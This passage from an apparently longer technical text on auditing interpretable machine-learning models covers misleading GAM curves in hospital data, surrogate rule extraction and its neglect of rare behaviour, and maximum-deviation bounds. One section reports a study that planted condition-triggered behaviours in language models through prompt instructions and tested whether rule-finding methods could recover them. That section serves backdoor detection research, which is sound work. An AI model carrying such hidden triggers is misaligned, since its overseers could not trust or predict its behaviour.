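| Heart rate (pneumonia) | Odd shape, with no distinction between rates of 40 and 120 | Normal rates stored as zero | No patient has a recorded rate in that range |
| Age (pneumonia) | Small jump at 67 | Retirement, with changes in activity and insurance | None |
| Age (pneumonia) | Small jump at 86 | Doctors treat the very old differently | None, and the curve is uncertain there |
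| Oxygen ratio (intensive care) | Sharp drop at 332 | Missing values replaced by the average | The average is 332 |
| Systolic blood pressure (intensive care) | Dips near 175, 200 and 225 | Doctors treat patients more aggressively above these values | Doctors use these thresholds, but a simulation produced similar shapes |

The oxygen ratio measures how well a patient's lungs transfer oxygen to the blood. Doctors often don't measure it in healthier patients, so filling in missing values with the average gave a large group of low-risk patients a ratio of exactly 332. Explainable boosting machines, which are GAMs built from small trees, showed a sharp drop in predicted risk at that value. GAMs built from smooth curves, called splines, could not bend quickly enough to follow the drop. This distorted their curve between 300 and 600, and they underestimated the risk for patients who actually had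 values in that range. Someone reading the spline model would have seen a harmless-looking curve and missed both the data fault and the prediction errors it caused.

The blood-pressure dips are harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues ran a simulation that kept the patients' real measurements but generated new outcomes from curves they chose. Even when the true blood-pressure curve was smooth, the tree-based GAMs produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. Treatment thresholds may well affect the real patients, but we can't establish that from the shape of the curve alone.

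Outside medicine, *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes how its researchers read and edited an explainable boosting machine that scans satellite images for overshooting tops, the domes of cloud above severe thunderstorms.

### Equally accurate models with contradictory curves

Experts may draw different conclusions from two GAMs that are equally accurate. Chang and colleagues trained three kinds of GAM to predict rearrest from the Broward County records, all with AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745. One model suggested no racial bias in the data, while the spline model suggested strong bias. The spline model also showed risk rising steeply with the length of a person's jail stay, whereas another model showed no effect.

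Correlated features, such as the lender's records of annual income and monthly salary, make such disagreements possible. They can also divide an effect between curves. Suppose hospital records contain both an asthma diagnosis and an inhaler prescription, and nearly every patient has both or neither. If the two together lower the risk score by 0.8, a GAM can subtract 0.8 for the diagnosis, 0.8 for the inhaler, or 0.4 for each. All three versions make the same predictions except for the rare patient who has only one of the two, such as a diagnosis but no inhaler, so their held-out accuracy is nearly the same. A doctor who checks the asthma curve will see asthma lowering the risk score by 0.8 in the first version, a flat line in the second, and a drop of only 0.4 in the third. With ten correlated features, each curve might show only a slight dip that nobody would question.

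The training algorithm determines how a model divides an effect among correlated features. A standard explainable boosting machine adjusts the features in turn, which tends to spread the effect across all of them. Chang and colleagues also built a sparse version that adjusts whichever feature reduces the error most at each step, so it relies on a few strong features and largely ignores the rest. Sparse models are quicker to read, but they can hide a bias by moving it from race to a seemingly neutral feature correlated with race.

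Sparse models can also ignore features that matter only to small groups. On census data from 32,561 people, the sparse model's error was 5.3% higher than the standard model's, using a measure that penalises wrong predictions more when they are confident. For the 271 people in the racial category "Other", it was 19.1% higher. In the Broward County data, the sparse model's error was 0.5% higher overall and 6.5% higher for 31 Asian defendants, but 2.3% lower for 11 Native American defendants. Groups of 31 and 11 are too small to prove much, so the census figures are better evidence.

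Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs over splines, partly because splines make overconfident predictions where data are scarce. One of them, Caruana, helped to develop the explainable boosting machine, but it came third of the main methods in their simulations over a range of true curves. Each algorithm was best at recovering the kind of curve it tends to produce. Since the true curves in a real dataset are unknown, a careful reader could train several kinds of GAM and distrust any feature whose curve differs between them. Pair terms need the same caution, because redundant features can produce spurious ones, as Charran and Das Mahapatra (2023) note in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*.

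A missing feature is a more basic problem because it has no curve to read. None of the 46 features in the pneumonia data records pregnancy, so the flaw that the original researchers imagined and worried about could not have its own curve. If pregnant women did receive special care, the effect would show up faintly in the terms for age and gender, where a reader would hardly recognise it. The asthma pattern arose because the data did not include the treatment each patient received, and experts could spot it only because asthma was one of the features.

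### An objection to trusting simplicity

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, questions whether readability is a good reason to trust a medical model. He thinks hospitals need a better reason to prefer simple models than the common one, that simple theories seem more elegant or closer to the truth. He considers opacity a problem only when it gets in the way of some purpose. A medical model has to keep working on new kinds of patients, and clinicians have to know when to overrule it. For the first purpose, he writes, transparency is "neither necessary nor sufficient". A developer might instead collect data so varied that new cases rarely fall outside it, or remove every misleading signal from the data.

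Grote doubts that either alternative would work alone, because medical datasets are usually small and contain too many misleading signals to remove. He ends up defending interpretable models, though he suspects very simple ones may not be feasible in medicine. He sees more promise in neural networks with some readable components, such as one that examines mammograms using a method modelled on how radiologists reason from past cases. This gives up much of the ability to find hidden flaws, because a partly readable network still has a part that nobody can read or check, which was the argument against the pneumonia network.

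A rival view, which Grote calls reliabilism, is that doctors should accept an opaque model once its benefits are established, as they accept a drug whose mechanism is unknown. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed testing a model's benefits by giving randomly chosen clinicians access to its predictions. Unlike a held-out test, this trial would have measured what happens when doctors act on the predictions. But reading the rules revealed the asthma problem before anyone was at risk, whereas the trial could have revealed it only after asthma patients had come to harm, and an average over all patients might still have hidden it.

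### Flaws that readers missed

Case reports don't show how often reading a model reveals its flaws, partly because teams publish discoveries like the asthma rule. A team that notices nothing usually has nothing to publish, whether the model was sound or the team overlooked a flaw. The apartment experiments showed that members of the public can overlook a fault even when they can see the relevant weight, but there is no comparable count of how often experts overlook flaws when reading medical models.

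In the pneumonia case, the first readers probably missed some flaws. According to Caruana and colleagues, the original project did not recognise the patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain. If these have the same cause as the asthma pattern, the first readers found one of three flaws, and the other two went unnoticed for about twenty years. The later readers had the advantage of already knowing about the asthma pattern.

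Some discoveries are also less impressive because the flaw was already documented. Caruana and colleagues present the gap in recorded heart rates as a surprising feature of the data that they discovered through the curve. But a note to a table in the 1997 paper had already explained that the database stored both normal and missing values as zero. The curve was a useful reminder of something they could have learned from that note.

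Case reports also tend to leave out false alarms. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, give some figures, although their auditor was the language model GPT-6 Astra, which queried the models instead of reading their curves. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 further copies, each with one planted flaw. Some of these flaws, like the asthma rule, reversed the effect of an established risk factor. The auditor found the flaw in 23 of the 24 copies, missing only the weakest reversal. However, its instructions named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and someone reading a new model has no such list.

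The auditor also reported an average of 22.5 other problems per audit for explainable boosting machines and 1.5 for logistic regression. Most were small steps in the curves of tree-based models. In the eight models without planted flaws, it labelled 601 relationships as unexpected. Only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. If this is typical, most surprising details in a flexible model's curves are noise, and an expert who finds a plausible explanation for each will usually be wrong.

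Checking against later patients filters out noise but does not identify dangerous patterns. The asthma pattern would pass the check, because later asthma patients would also receive intensive care. Recognising the danger required medical knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma.

That kind of judgement takes time for each curve, and some models have thousands. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GAM with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their paper shows the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, rather than going through the whole model. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) warns that such models become much less transparent with hundreds or thousands of terms.

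Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms so that experts see the most important first. One way is to rank terms by how much accuracy falls without them, which would put a flaw that affects five patients near the bottom. Another is to rank terms by the largest amount they can add to or subtract from any patient's score, which would bring a rare but extreme flaw to the top. A computer can do this ranking before anyone looks at a curve.

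## Tests of rules that summarise a whole model

Experts can read a GAM's curves one by one, but an opaque model has no curves, and a GAM with thousands of terms has too many. A developer can instead summarise either model's behaviour as a set of if-then rules, called a surrogate. Developers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of inputs in a given sample on which it agrees with the model. Like accuracy, fidelity hardly depends on rare inputs. The programs that search for rules also tend to discard rare behaviour before anyone measures fidelity.

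### How a program extracts rules

Most methods run the model on a large set of inputs and record its outputs. They then train a decision tree, or another readable model, to predict these outputs instead of the true outcomes. Each path through the tree gives one rule. This often produces too many rules to read, so the methods prune some and rank the rest.

Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, describe one such method, called Hierarchical Surrogate Rules. It sorts the values of each numerical feature into a few bins, by default low, medium and high, and then trains a forest of 100 decision trees on the model's outputs. The conditions on the path to each branching point or leaf form a candidate rule. A rule's coverage is the share of all cases that meet its conditions. Its fidelity is the share of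 those cases where the model's output matches the rule's prediction, and its length is the number of conditions.

The user sets a minimum fidelity, a minimum coverage and a maximum length. The program searches each tree from the top down, keeps the first candidate on each path to meet all three limits, and ignores everything below it. Some of the ignored candidates may have higher fidelity, but Yuan and colleagues prefer short rules that cover many cases.

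The program then chooses a small set of rules from the candidates. It starts with the rule that covers the most cases, then repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most remaining cases. It stops when no rule would add at least 0.5% of the cases covered by at least one candidate. It then arranges the chosen rules in a tree, so that rules with the same opening conditions share a branch.

Yuan and colleagues compared this method with a single surrogate tree on ten datasets, requiring a fidelity of at least 85% for each rule. On most two-class datasets, rules with at most two conditions covered all the cases, while the single tree needed longer rules. About 15 rules were enough for nine of the ten datasets. These figures come from the same data the program used to build the rules, so they do not measure how well the rules would work on new cases.

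Two well-known variants start from different candidates. *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations* (Verma and Gupta, 2021) describes MUSE as collecting combinations of conditions that occur often in the data, then searching for a set of rules that balances fidelity against length and ambiguity. Rare combinations therefore never become candidates. GLocalX merges rules that explain single predictions into a description of the whole model, so the description depends on which predictions somebody chose to explain.

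### Why rare behaviour drops out

The loan tree's exception for heavily indebted people with thirty or more credit accounts is easy to lose in this process. Suppose that one tree in the forest copies the loan tree exactly, and set the binning aside for the moment. The walk down this copy returns different rules depending on the minimum fidelity:

| Minimum fidelity | Rules returned | Agreement with the loan tree |
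|---|---|---|
| 80% | Score below 600: refuse. Score 600 or more: approve. | 81.0% |
| 85% | Score below 600 with a guarantor: approve. Score below 600 without one: refuse. Score 600 or more, repayments at most 40% of income: approve. Score 600 or more, repayments above 40%: refuse. | 99.995% |

With the higher limit, the program finds everything except the thirty-account exception. It stops one step too early, at "score 600 or more, repayments above 40%". The loan tree refuses 99.97% of those people, so raising the minimum fidelity to 99.9% would make no difference. Even if a rule for the exception became a candidate, it would cover 0.005% of the cases, a hundredth of what the next step requires. Binning would remove the exception even earlier, because the "high" bin would hold about a third of all borrowers and the program could not express "thirty or more".

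Yuan and colleagues saw something similar in obesity data. When they required each rule to cover more cases, the rule set as a whole covered slightly fewer. They suggest that some outliers do not fit any rule that covers enough cases.

Even if the exception survived, readers might overlook it. Yuan and colleagues watched seven practitioners at a bank use the team's rules to study a loan model. The practitioners almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at once, although longer rules were on the screen, and the thirty-account exception needs three. In a separate test, 24 students made hardly any mistakes answering questions about a display of the rules. That test shows that people can read the display, but not that they would notice a flaw in it.

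The four rules in the table have a fidelity of 99.995%, yet they are wrong about everyone in leaf E. Rules with a fidelity of 99.5% could be wrong about every member of a group of 5,000 people in a population of a million. *UNAD+* (Alzubi and Stahl, 2026) uses a surrogate tree to explain a random forest that detects attacks in network traffic. The forest had only eight training examples of infiltration and one of SQL injection, an attack on databases. A surrogate that misdescribed how the forest treats both kinds of attack could still have nearly perfect fidelity over the millions of records in the dataset.

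High fidelity can also mean little when a model usually gives the same output. If a model approves 80% of applicants, a rule that predicts approval for a random half of them will be right 80% of the time. Verma and Gupta therefore rate rules by mutual information, which measures how much one learns about the model's output from knowing whether the rule applies. The random rule scores zero. Rules that rarely apply still score badly, and even a perfectly accurate rule for leaf E would score about 12,000 times lower than "score below 600, no guarantor: refuse".

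RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu introduced in 2008, has the preference for common behaviour written into its formula. It turns the paths of many trees into rules and gives each rule a weight w, and its prediction for a case adds up the weights of all the rules that apply. It ranks the rules by

importance = |w| · √(s(1 − s))

where s is the share of cases that the rule covers. The square root is 0.5 for a rule that covers half the cases, about 0.03 for one that covers 1 in 1,000, and 0.007 for leaf E. Two rules can therefore change the output by the same amount and differ in importance by a factor of 70. The formula makes sense for its purpose, because the square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no feature that holds for a share s of cases. It measures how much of the variation across the population comes from the rule, which is of little use to someone looking for a rare but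 severe fault.

RuleFit's selection step is harder still on rare rules. It chooses the weights that minimise half the sum of squared errors plus a penalty of α times the sum of the absolute weights, a technique known as LASSO. Suppose a rule covers n cases that no other rule covers, and the model's output for these cases is higher by δ than it would otherwise be. The best weight is then

w = δ − α/n if δ is greater than α/n, and 0 otherwise

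A rule that covers 5 cases stays on the list only if its effect is 10,000 times as large as that of a rule that covers 50,000 cases.

### Planted triggers in language models

*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) tested whether global explanation methods can recover a known rule from a language model's behaviour. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

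Rule-finding programs need tables of numbers, so the experiment had to turn texts into scores. Each model first rated between 4,179 and 10,544 topics related to climate, health or gender equality from 1 to 5 on eleven properties, such as how common, technical, controversial or positive the topic is. The model was then asked to explain each topic. The ratings were the inputs, and the outputs were seven scores for each explanation. Ordinary software scored its length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity, and a language model rated how slanted, overloaded or oversimplified it was.

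Sovrano then planted behaviour by adding an instruction to the prompt whenever a topic's ratings met a certain condition. There were three versions:

- In the first, the model had to write one sentence about a topic with a commonality rating of 4 or less, and several paragraphs about any other topic.
- In the second, it had to write several paragraphs about topics rated at most 2 for commonality and at least 3 for positivity. If positivity was 4 or more, it also had to present the topic in a subjective, negative way.
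- The third added convoluted language for topics with an interdisciplinarity rating of 1, 3 or 5.

There are 14 triggers, counting each output score that a version should affect as a separate trigger. They are far from independent, because they come from only three sets of instructions.

Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, changes RuleFit in three places. It computes SHAP shares for all the topics to find which properties matter most overall, and its trees then use those properties more often. Its LASSO step penalises rules less if they use important properties. Finally, it ranks rules by |w| alone, without the square root, because a trigger may affect only a few topics.

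A method scored 1 for a trigger if the exact rule came first in its list, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the mean reciprocal rank at a cutoff of one:

| Type of trigger | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on one property | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Conditions joined by "and" | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Version with disconnected ratings (1, 3 or 5) | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| All triggers | 0.314 | 0.571 |

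RuleSHAP put the exact rule first for 40 of the 70 combinations of model and trigger, and RuleFit did so for 22. Plain decision trees recovered none, probably because every rule from a tree includes all the conditions on its path and so tends to contain extra ones. Without SHAP to guide its choice of properties, RuleSHAP's score for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.50 to 0.07.

The disconnected ratings are hard to recover because a rule that joins conditions with "and" can cover only one unbroken range of a property, so describing 1, 3 and 5 takes three rules. Even the score of 0.40 overstates the method's performance, since some triggers in that group repeat conditions from the second version. For instance, the top rule for the length of GPT-4o's explanations was "commonality at most 0.5 and positivity above 0.5" (on a scale where the top rating is 1), which contains no disconnected range.

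RuleSHAP's advantage over RuleFit nearly disappears if a rule only has to apply to the right topics. Sovrano measured this with a correlation that is 1 when a rule applies to exactly the topics that met the planted condition and 0 when it does no better than chance. The median for the top-ranked rule was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. Most of RuleFit's misses must therefore have been rules with slightly different conditions that applied to much the same topics. The difference could still matter for topics outside the sample, where one rule may apply and the other may not.

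RuleSHAP's lists contained between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, counting all seven output scores. In total, they had 12.4% fewer rules than RuleFit's, but still far too many to read. A good ranking makes such a list usable only for behaviours near the top.

The experiment was also easier than a real investigation, because the planted conditions used the same eleven ratings that the rule-finding programs received. If a model behaved oddly whenever a topic involved a particular company, no combination of those ratings would describe the trigger. The conditions were not designed to be rare either. Sovrano asked each model for at least 60 topics at every level of every property, in each of the three subject areas. When RuleSHAP computes SHAP shares, it replaces each altered combination of ratings with the nearest real topic, so the shares contain no information about combinations that no topic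 has. RuleSHAP drops the square root but keeps the LASSO step, which disadvantages rules with few cases.

The age of the models matters less for the planted triggers. Newer models would probably follow the added instructions at least as well, which should make the triggers easier to recover. But the rules that RuleSHAP found in the unaltered models, such as the rule that GPT-4o writes more about common topics, may not hold for today's models.

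One of those rules picked out 173 topics, mostly uncommon and negative, on which Llama 3.1 8B wrote rather subjectively. Telling the model to be objective about them lowered its average subjectivity score from 0.53 to 0.15. This shows that developers can use a rule to decide where to intervene, but the same instruction would presumably have worked on other topics too. Sovrano advises treating extracted rules as hypotheses to check by changing the inputs, not as causes.

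### The right predictions for the wrong reasons

Rules can match a model on every case in a sample and still describe it wrongly. Verma and Gupta give an example with four loan customers. The two over 25 live in California, and the two under 25 live in Texas. A model that predicts repayment for all Californians agrees on all four with the rule "if age is over 25, predict repayment". A 40-year-old Texan would expose the mistake, but the sample includes none.

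To find out how common this problem is, Verma and Gupta built sets of 20 rules for models of ten datasets, using several methods including their own, called MAGIX. They measured how often the rules predicted the model's output on three kinds of data. The first consisted of ordinary held-out cases. For the second, they drew each feature separately from its usual distribution, which breaks up correlations like the one between age and state. For the third, they drew each feature evenly from its whole range, so rare values became as common as any others. These are the results for MAGIX on five of the datasets:

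| Dataset | Ordinary cases | Correlations broken | All values equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statlog | 99.6% | 81.7% | 33.0% |
| Mushroom | 97.4% | 72.5% | 31.1% |
| Abalone | 90.1% | 57.7% | 10.9% |
| Car | 94.1% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 96.5% | 91.5% | 91.8% |

The rules for Statlog look better than the rules for cars on ordinary cases, but they are a much worse description of the model. MAGIX was not always the most robust method. A surrogate tree for Statlog started lower, at 93.9%, but fell only to 46.9%. Simplified versions of neural networks can also behave differently from the originals on new data.

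Many of the artificial cases could never occur, such as an abalone with a tiny shell and an enormous weight, and nobody needs a correct description of how a model would treat them. Still, the low scores show that the extracted rules had high fidelity on ordinary cases without capturing the model's actual rule. The scores don't measure how often the extracted rules would fail on unusual cases that do occur.

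Running the unchanged model on artificial cases as well, and building the rules from the enlarged dataset, can improve the rules but does not always do so. For a dataset of basketball players, this raised MAGIX's score on the third kind of data from 71.9% to 89.4%. For Statlog, the score fell from 33.0% to 19.3%. For abalones, it rose by only three points, while the score on ordinary cases dropped from 90.1% to 79.0%. Twenty rules may be too few to describe some models over their whole range of inputs.

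Anyone who wants a model to look good can choose the most flattering of several equally faithful rule sets. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, took a model that relied on features its users would object to, such as race, and produced rule sets that mentioned only acceptable features correlated with the objectionable ones. These rule sets made people more willing to trust the model. Measuring fidelity could not expose the deception, because the rule sets agreed closely with the model's outputs. Someone with access to the model could have exposed it by changing a person's recorded race and running the model again.

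Companies already use extracted rules for this kind of check. Verma and Gupta, who worked at Adobe, report that a marketing platform produced MAGIX reports for more than 100 organisations. At one financial company, marketers scanned the rules for patterns that broke the law or contradicted expert knowledge, and switched the model off if they found any. The daily report had about 300 rules, which predicted 71% of the model's outputs on average. An unlawful pattern could easily have been in the other 29% of outputs, or in a rule that used a harmless feature in place of a protected one.

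### Rules that do not hold for every input they cover

A bank may tell a rejected applicant that it refuses everyone with a certain income and work history. The applicant can be sure of equal treatment only if this rule has no exceptions. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, call a rule globally consistent if the model gives the same decision for every possible input that meets the rule's conditions. Their rules explain single decisions, as those from Anchors do, but each is meant to hold for all the inputs it covers.

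Checking that claim directly is rarely feasible. If a rule fixes 10 of 34 features and each of the others has ten possible values, there are 10²⁴ combinations to check. Existing methods check only some of them. MinSetCover, by Rudin and Shaposhnik, checks a rule against the cases in a database, while Anchors uses a random sample.

Geng and colleagues used Anchors and MinSetCover to produce 10,000 explanations each for a decision tree trained on census data. They found exceptions to about 87% of the rules from Anchors and 97.4% of those from MinSetCover. In another test, the model was a single rule with six conditions, and only 7.8% of Anchors' explanations and 1.3% of MinSetCover's were globally consistent.

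A rule counts as a failure in these percentages if it has even one exception among billions of combinations, and that exception may be an impossible person, such as a retired teenager. Anchors guarantees only that its rule holds with high probability, so these failures do not break its guarantee. But a bank that relied on such a rule to tell customers "everybody like you gets refused" would often be wrong.

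The proposed solution uses counterfactuals, which are altered cases that receive the other decision. A rule without exceptions excludes all of them, so a program can improve a rule by searching for counterfactuals that still satisfy it. Suppose the loan tree refuses an applicant with a score of 700, repayments of 45% of income and six credit accounts. The program might start with the rule "refuse if the score is 700 or more and repayments are 45% of income or more". It then searches for an approved applicant who meets both conditions and finds one with thirty accounts. It adds the condition "six accounts or fewer", searches again and finds nothing, because the new rule has no exceptions.

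This improves on ranking rules by average fidelity, because a single exception counts as much as a thousand. A search of this kind can therefore reveal the thirty-account exception from the explanation of an ordinary refusal, but the short anchor for the same refusal omits it.

The method's reliability depends on how well it searches for exceptions to its rules. It always produced consistent rules for the two decision trees in the study, but between 1% and 23% of its rules for two neural networks had exceptions, depending on the network and the version of the method. The true figures could be higher, because Geng and colleagues used the same search program to build and judge the rules, and it may have missed some exceptions.

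### Contradictions and redundancy in models made of rules

Some models consist of rules from the start, like the ones that predicted pneumonia deaths in Pittsburgh. The rules are the model, so their fidelity to it doesn't need testing. But a reader can still misjudge what the model does if several rules apply to the same case.

Suppose a bank uses the rules "refuse if the credit score is below 600" and "approve if the applicant has a guarantor". The rules give opposite decisions for an applicant with a score of 550 and a guarantor, so the outcome depends on how the software settles conflicts. A rule list applies the first rule that matches. MAGIX applies the rule that has been right more often, and other systems combine the rules by vote. Someone who reads only the two rules cannot know what will happen to this applicant. Testing on past cases would not reveal the conflict either if no past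 applicant had both a low score and a guarantor.

Decision trees avoid contradictions because every case ends up in exactly one leaf. Rule lists avoid them too, but each rule has the unstated condition that none of the earlier ones applied, so the twentieth rule means little without the first nineteen. Yuan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people interpreted unordered rules faster and more accurately than ordered ones, but unordered rules can contradict each other.

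Redundancy is a milder fault. The rule "refuse applicants under 25 with a score below 600 and no guarantor" is redundant if the model already refuses everyone with a score below 600 and no guarantor, but it suggests that the bank discriminates by age. A single rule can also contain redundant conditions. Geng and colleagues found that rules from Anchors usually had three or four.

Redundancy also makes models harder to repair. The Pittsburgh researchers could delete the asthma rule, but their models had as many as 427 rules. Anyone who deletes a rule has to check that no other rule makes the same prediction for the same patients before relying on the repair. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) finds that widely used rule-learning programs produce models with contradictory overlaps or redundant parts.

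Software can find contradictions without any test cases. If each condition sets a range for one feature, two rules overlap exactly when their ranges overlap for every feature they share. A set of 427 rules has 90,951 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. The check is exact, so it finds an overlap that affects one person in a million as easily as one that affects half the population. Somebody must then decide what the model should do where the rules conflict.

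RuleFit and RuleSHAP add up the weights of overlapping rules, so the rules do not contradict each other, but the overlap makes the list harder to read. In the rules for GPT-4o's explanations, one rule adds about 2,006 characters to the predicted length for uncommon, positive topics. Two more rules add 111 and 101 characters for some of the same topics if they are also fairly interdisciplinary. To predict the length for one topic, a reader would have to find all the rules that apply to it and add up their weights.

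### Querying a tree instead of reading it

Another way to cope with a long list of rules is to ask questions about it. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a program that translates each path of a decision tree into a set of inequalities. Users add their own conditions, and the program finds the inputs that satisfy both the inequalities and the conditions. It returns regions of inputs instead of single examples. It can also handle a rule-based model if exactly one rule applies to each case.

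A loan officer could ask it which applicants the loan tree approves among those with a score of 600 or more and repayments above 40% of income. Only one path fits, so the answer would be those with thirty or more credit accounts. The answer would be the same however few past borrowers match this description.

The officer doesn't need to suspect that path. ReasonX can compare two applicants in one query, so the officer could ask for a pair who differ only in their number of credit accounts, where the tree approves only the one with more. Any such pair would violate the general expectation that having more accounts should not help. State and colleagues similarly compared two trees trained on different halves of a census dataset. They found that capital gains between 5,095.5 and 5,119 were enough to change one tree's prediction for a certain person but not the other tree's.

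These answers are exact when the tree is the model in use, but when it is a surrogate for an opaque model, their accuracy depends on how closely the tree imitates that model. In one demonstration on the census data, a three-level surrogate tree agreed with the original model on 92.1% of held-out cases. A deeper tree would agree more often, but its rules would be longer.

ReasonX reduces this problem by testing its answers on the original model. For a region where the surrogate predicts a different decision, it draws 10,000 points evenly from the region and counts how often the original model makes the same prediction as the surrogate. In the census example, the predictions matched on 99.8% of the points. Unlike ordinary fidelity, this method tests a region with five past borrowers as thoroughly as one with fifty thousand, because every point comes from the region being tested.

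The count is still an average, but over a region instead of a population. By the rule of three, finding no disagreement in 10,000 points would rule out only exceptions that fill more than about 1/3,333 of the region. Drawing points evenly also ignores correlations between features, so many points may describe people who do not exist. The test requires limits on every numerical feature and a fixed value for every other feature, so a user may need many queries to cover all the combinations.

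A stronger guarantee would need a proven limit on how much the surrogate's output can differ from the original model's. Conclusions about the surrogate would then apply to the original model. Without such a limit, an exact answer about the surrogate remains a hypothesis about the original model.

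## Computing a model's most extreme outputs

ReasonX can find a strange exception in a decision tree, but only if the user asks a suitable question. A computer can also search for a model's most extreme output without the user first suspecting a problem. Wei and colleagues' method does this by computing the maximum deviation, which is the largest gap between the model's output and that of a trusted reference model. It can usually find this gap exactly if both models are simple enough for people to read.

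### The reference and the certification set

The user chooses a reference model f₀, a measure of difference D, and a certification set C, which contains every input that the model might conceivably receive. The maximum deviation of a model f is then

max D( f(x), f₀(x) ) over all x in C

The simplest reference is a constant, such as the average prediction. Wei and colleagues suggest better ones, including models that people have used for a long time, such as the FICO credit score in lending and the CHADS₂ stroke-risk score in medicine. Another is a small decision tree that engineers in a semiconductor factory might have checked against what they know of the process. The reference can also be an older model that a regulator has approved. In the United States, makers of medical devices can update an approved model if they show that the new version is substantially equivalent, and a small maximum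 deviation from the old model would support that claim.

For a yes-or-no task, the usual measure of difference is the gap between the two predicted probabilities. Comparing only the decisions would be less informative, because they can only be the same or different.

The certification set should include inputs that are very unlikely but possible, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. If the data have only a few features, the set can contain every combination of their values. For images, most combinations of pixels are meaningless, so Wei and colleagues propose using a collection of real examples and everything within some distance r of any of them.

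The formula does not depend on how common an input is. Wei and colleagues chose this because harmful outputs often occur on inputs that the data gave no reason to expect, and weighting inputs by their frequency would hide those cases. The disadvantage is that the largest gap may occur on an input that nobody will ever submit.

### Comparing two trees

A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf, so the gap between two trees' outputs is constant wherever a leaf of one overlaps a leaf of the other. A program can list all the overlapping pairs, calculate the gap for each, and keep the largest. A tree with 50 leaves and a reference tree with eight leaves have at most 400 pairs.

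For example, the loan tree can be compared with a reference, the four-rule summary that omits the thirty-account exception. Suppose each rule's probability is the repayment rate among the past borrowers it covers. Of the 20 pairs of leaves, one from each tree, only five overlap, and in four of these the two probabilities are almost equal. The fifth pair includes leaf E, where the loan tree gives a 100% chance of repayment and the reference gives 42%. The maximum deviation is therefore 58 percentage points, even though the two trees make the same decision for 99.995% of past borrowers.

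The program also reports where the largest gap occurs, in this case by listing leaf E's three conditions. Wei and colleagues consider this description as useful as the size of the gap, because an expert needs it to judge whether the output makes sense.

### Adding up the extremes of a GAM

A GAM's highest possible score is the sum of its curves' highest points, and its lowest is the sum of their lowest points. Suppose a GAM with three curves predicts whether a borrower will default, and its constant β₀ is zero. The scores are log-odds, which a fixed function converts into a probability p:

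p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

| Curve | Lowest point | Highest point |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −1.5 | 0.8 |
| Existing debt | −0.7 | 1.1 |
| Length of credit history | −2.0 | 0.4 |
| Total score | −4.2 | 2.3 |
| Probability of default | 1.5% | 90.9% |

If the reference always predicts 30%, the gap is 28.5 percentage points at the low end and 60.9 at the high end, so the maximum deviation is about 61 points. The input values at the highest point of each curve describe the borrower who produces this gap.

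If a GAM has 20 features and each curve has 32 steps, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of values, but this calculation only has to look up 640 numbers. It works only if the certification set allows all those combinations, so that each feature can take the value where its curve is most extreme, whatever the other features are. This may not hold when the model includes terms for pairs of features, because two terms that share a feature may reach their highest points at different values of it. Adding up the highest points then gives only an upper limit on the model's output. Wei and colleagues left pair terms out of the GAMs in their case studies.

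If the reference is a decision tree, the program repeats the calculation inside each leaf, using only the parts of the curves that the leaf's conditions allow. A tree with eight leaves requires 16 sums, two per leaf. If the reference is another GAM, the program subtracts one set of curves from the other and finds the extremes of the differences, measured in log-odds.

Comparing two GAMs in this way can expose disagreements that don't show up in held-out accuracy. In the earlier hospital example, one GAM subtracted 0.8 from the risk score for an asthma diagnosis and another subtracted 0.8 for an inhaler prescription. The program would return a maximum deviation of 0.8, which occurs for the rare patients who have only one of the two.

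### Forests and opaque models

To compute the output of a random forest or a set of boosted trees on a region, a program has to choose one leaf from each tree so that all the chosen leaves overlap. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, although in most of them the leaves do not all overlap.

Wei and colleagues adapt earlier search methods that treat each leaf as a point in a network and connect any two leaves that overlap. Each leaf is a box, and if every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, all the boxes in the group share a region. The program therefore searches for groups of mutually connected leaves, with one from each tree and one from the reference.

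The program builds each group one leaf at a time. At each step, it estimates the largest deviation the group could still reach by adding the most extreme leaf from each remaining tree that is compatible with the leaves already chosen. This estimate may be too high, because the added leaves may not overlap one another, but it is never too low. If the estimate is below the largest deviation already found, the program abandons the group. For example, if the program has already found a deviation of 45 points and a half-finished group could reach at most 40, it doesn't need to check any of the ways to complete that group.

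The program can stop at any time and report the largest deviation it has found, which is a lower bound on the maximum, and the largest that remains possible, which is an upper bound. Wei and colleagues stopped it after two hours.

If the model is opaque, the program can only query it and look for large outputs. The theory then limits how far the best deviation found can be from the true maximum, but only if the output does not change too abruptly. For two readable models that divide the inputs into π pieces, with a limited slope in each, this limit shrinks in proportion to

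(π / q)^(1/(d+2))

where q is the number of queries and d is the number of features. Halving it takes 2^(d+2) times as many queries, which is 128 times as many for five features and about four million times as many for 20. For opaque models, the limit can shrink even more slowly. Making only one of the two models readable doesn't improve the guarantee, since the other may still change abruptly anywhere.

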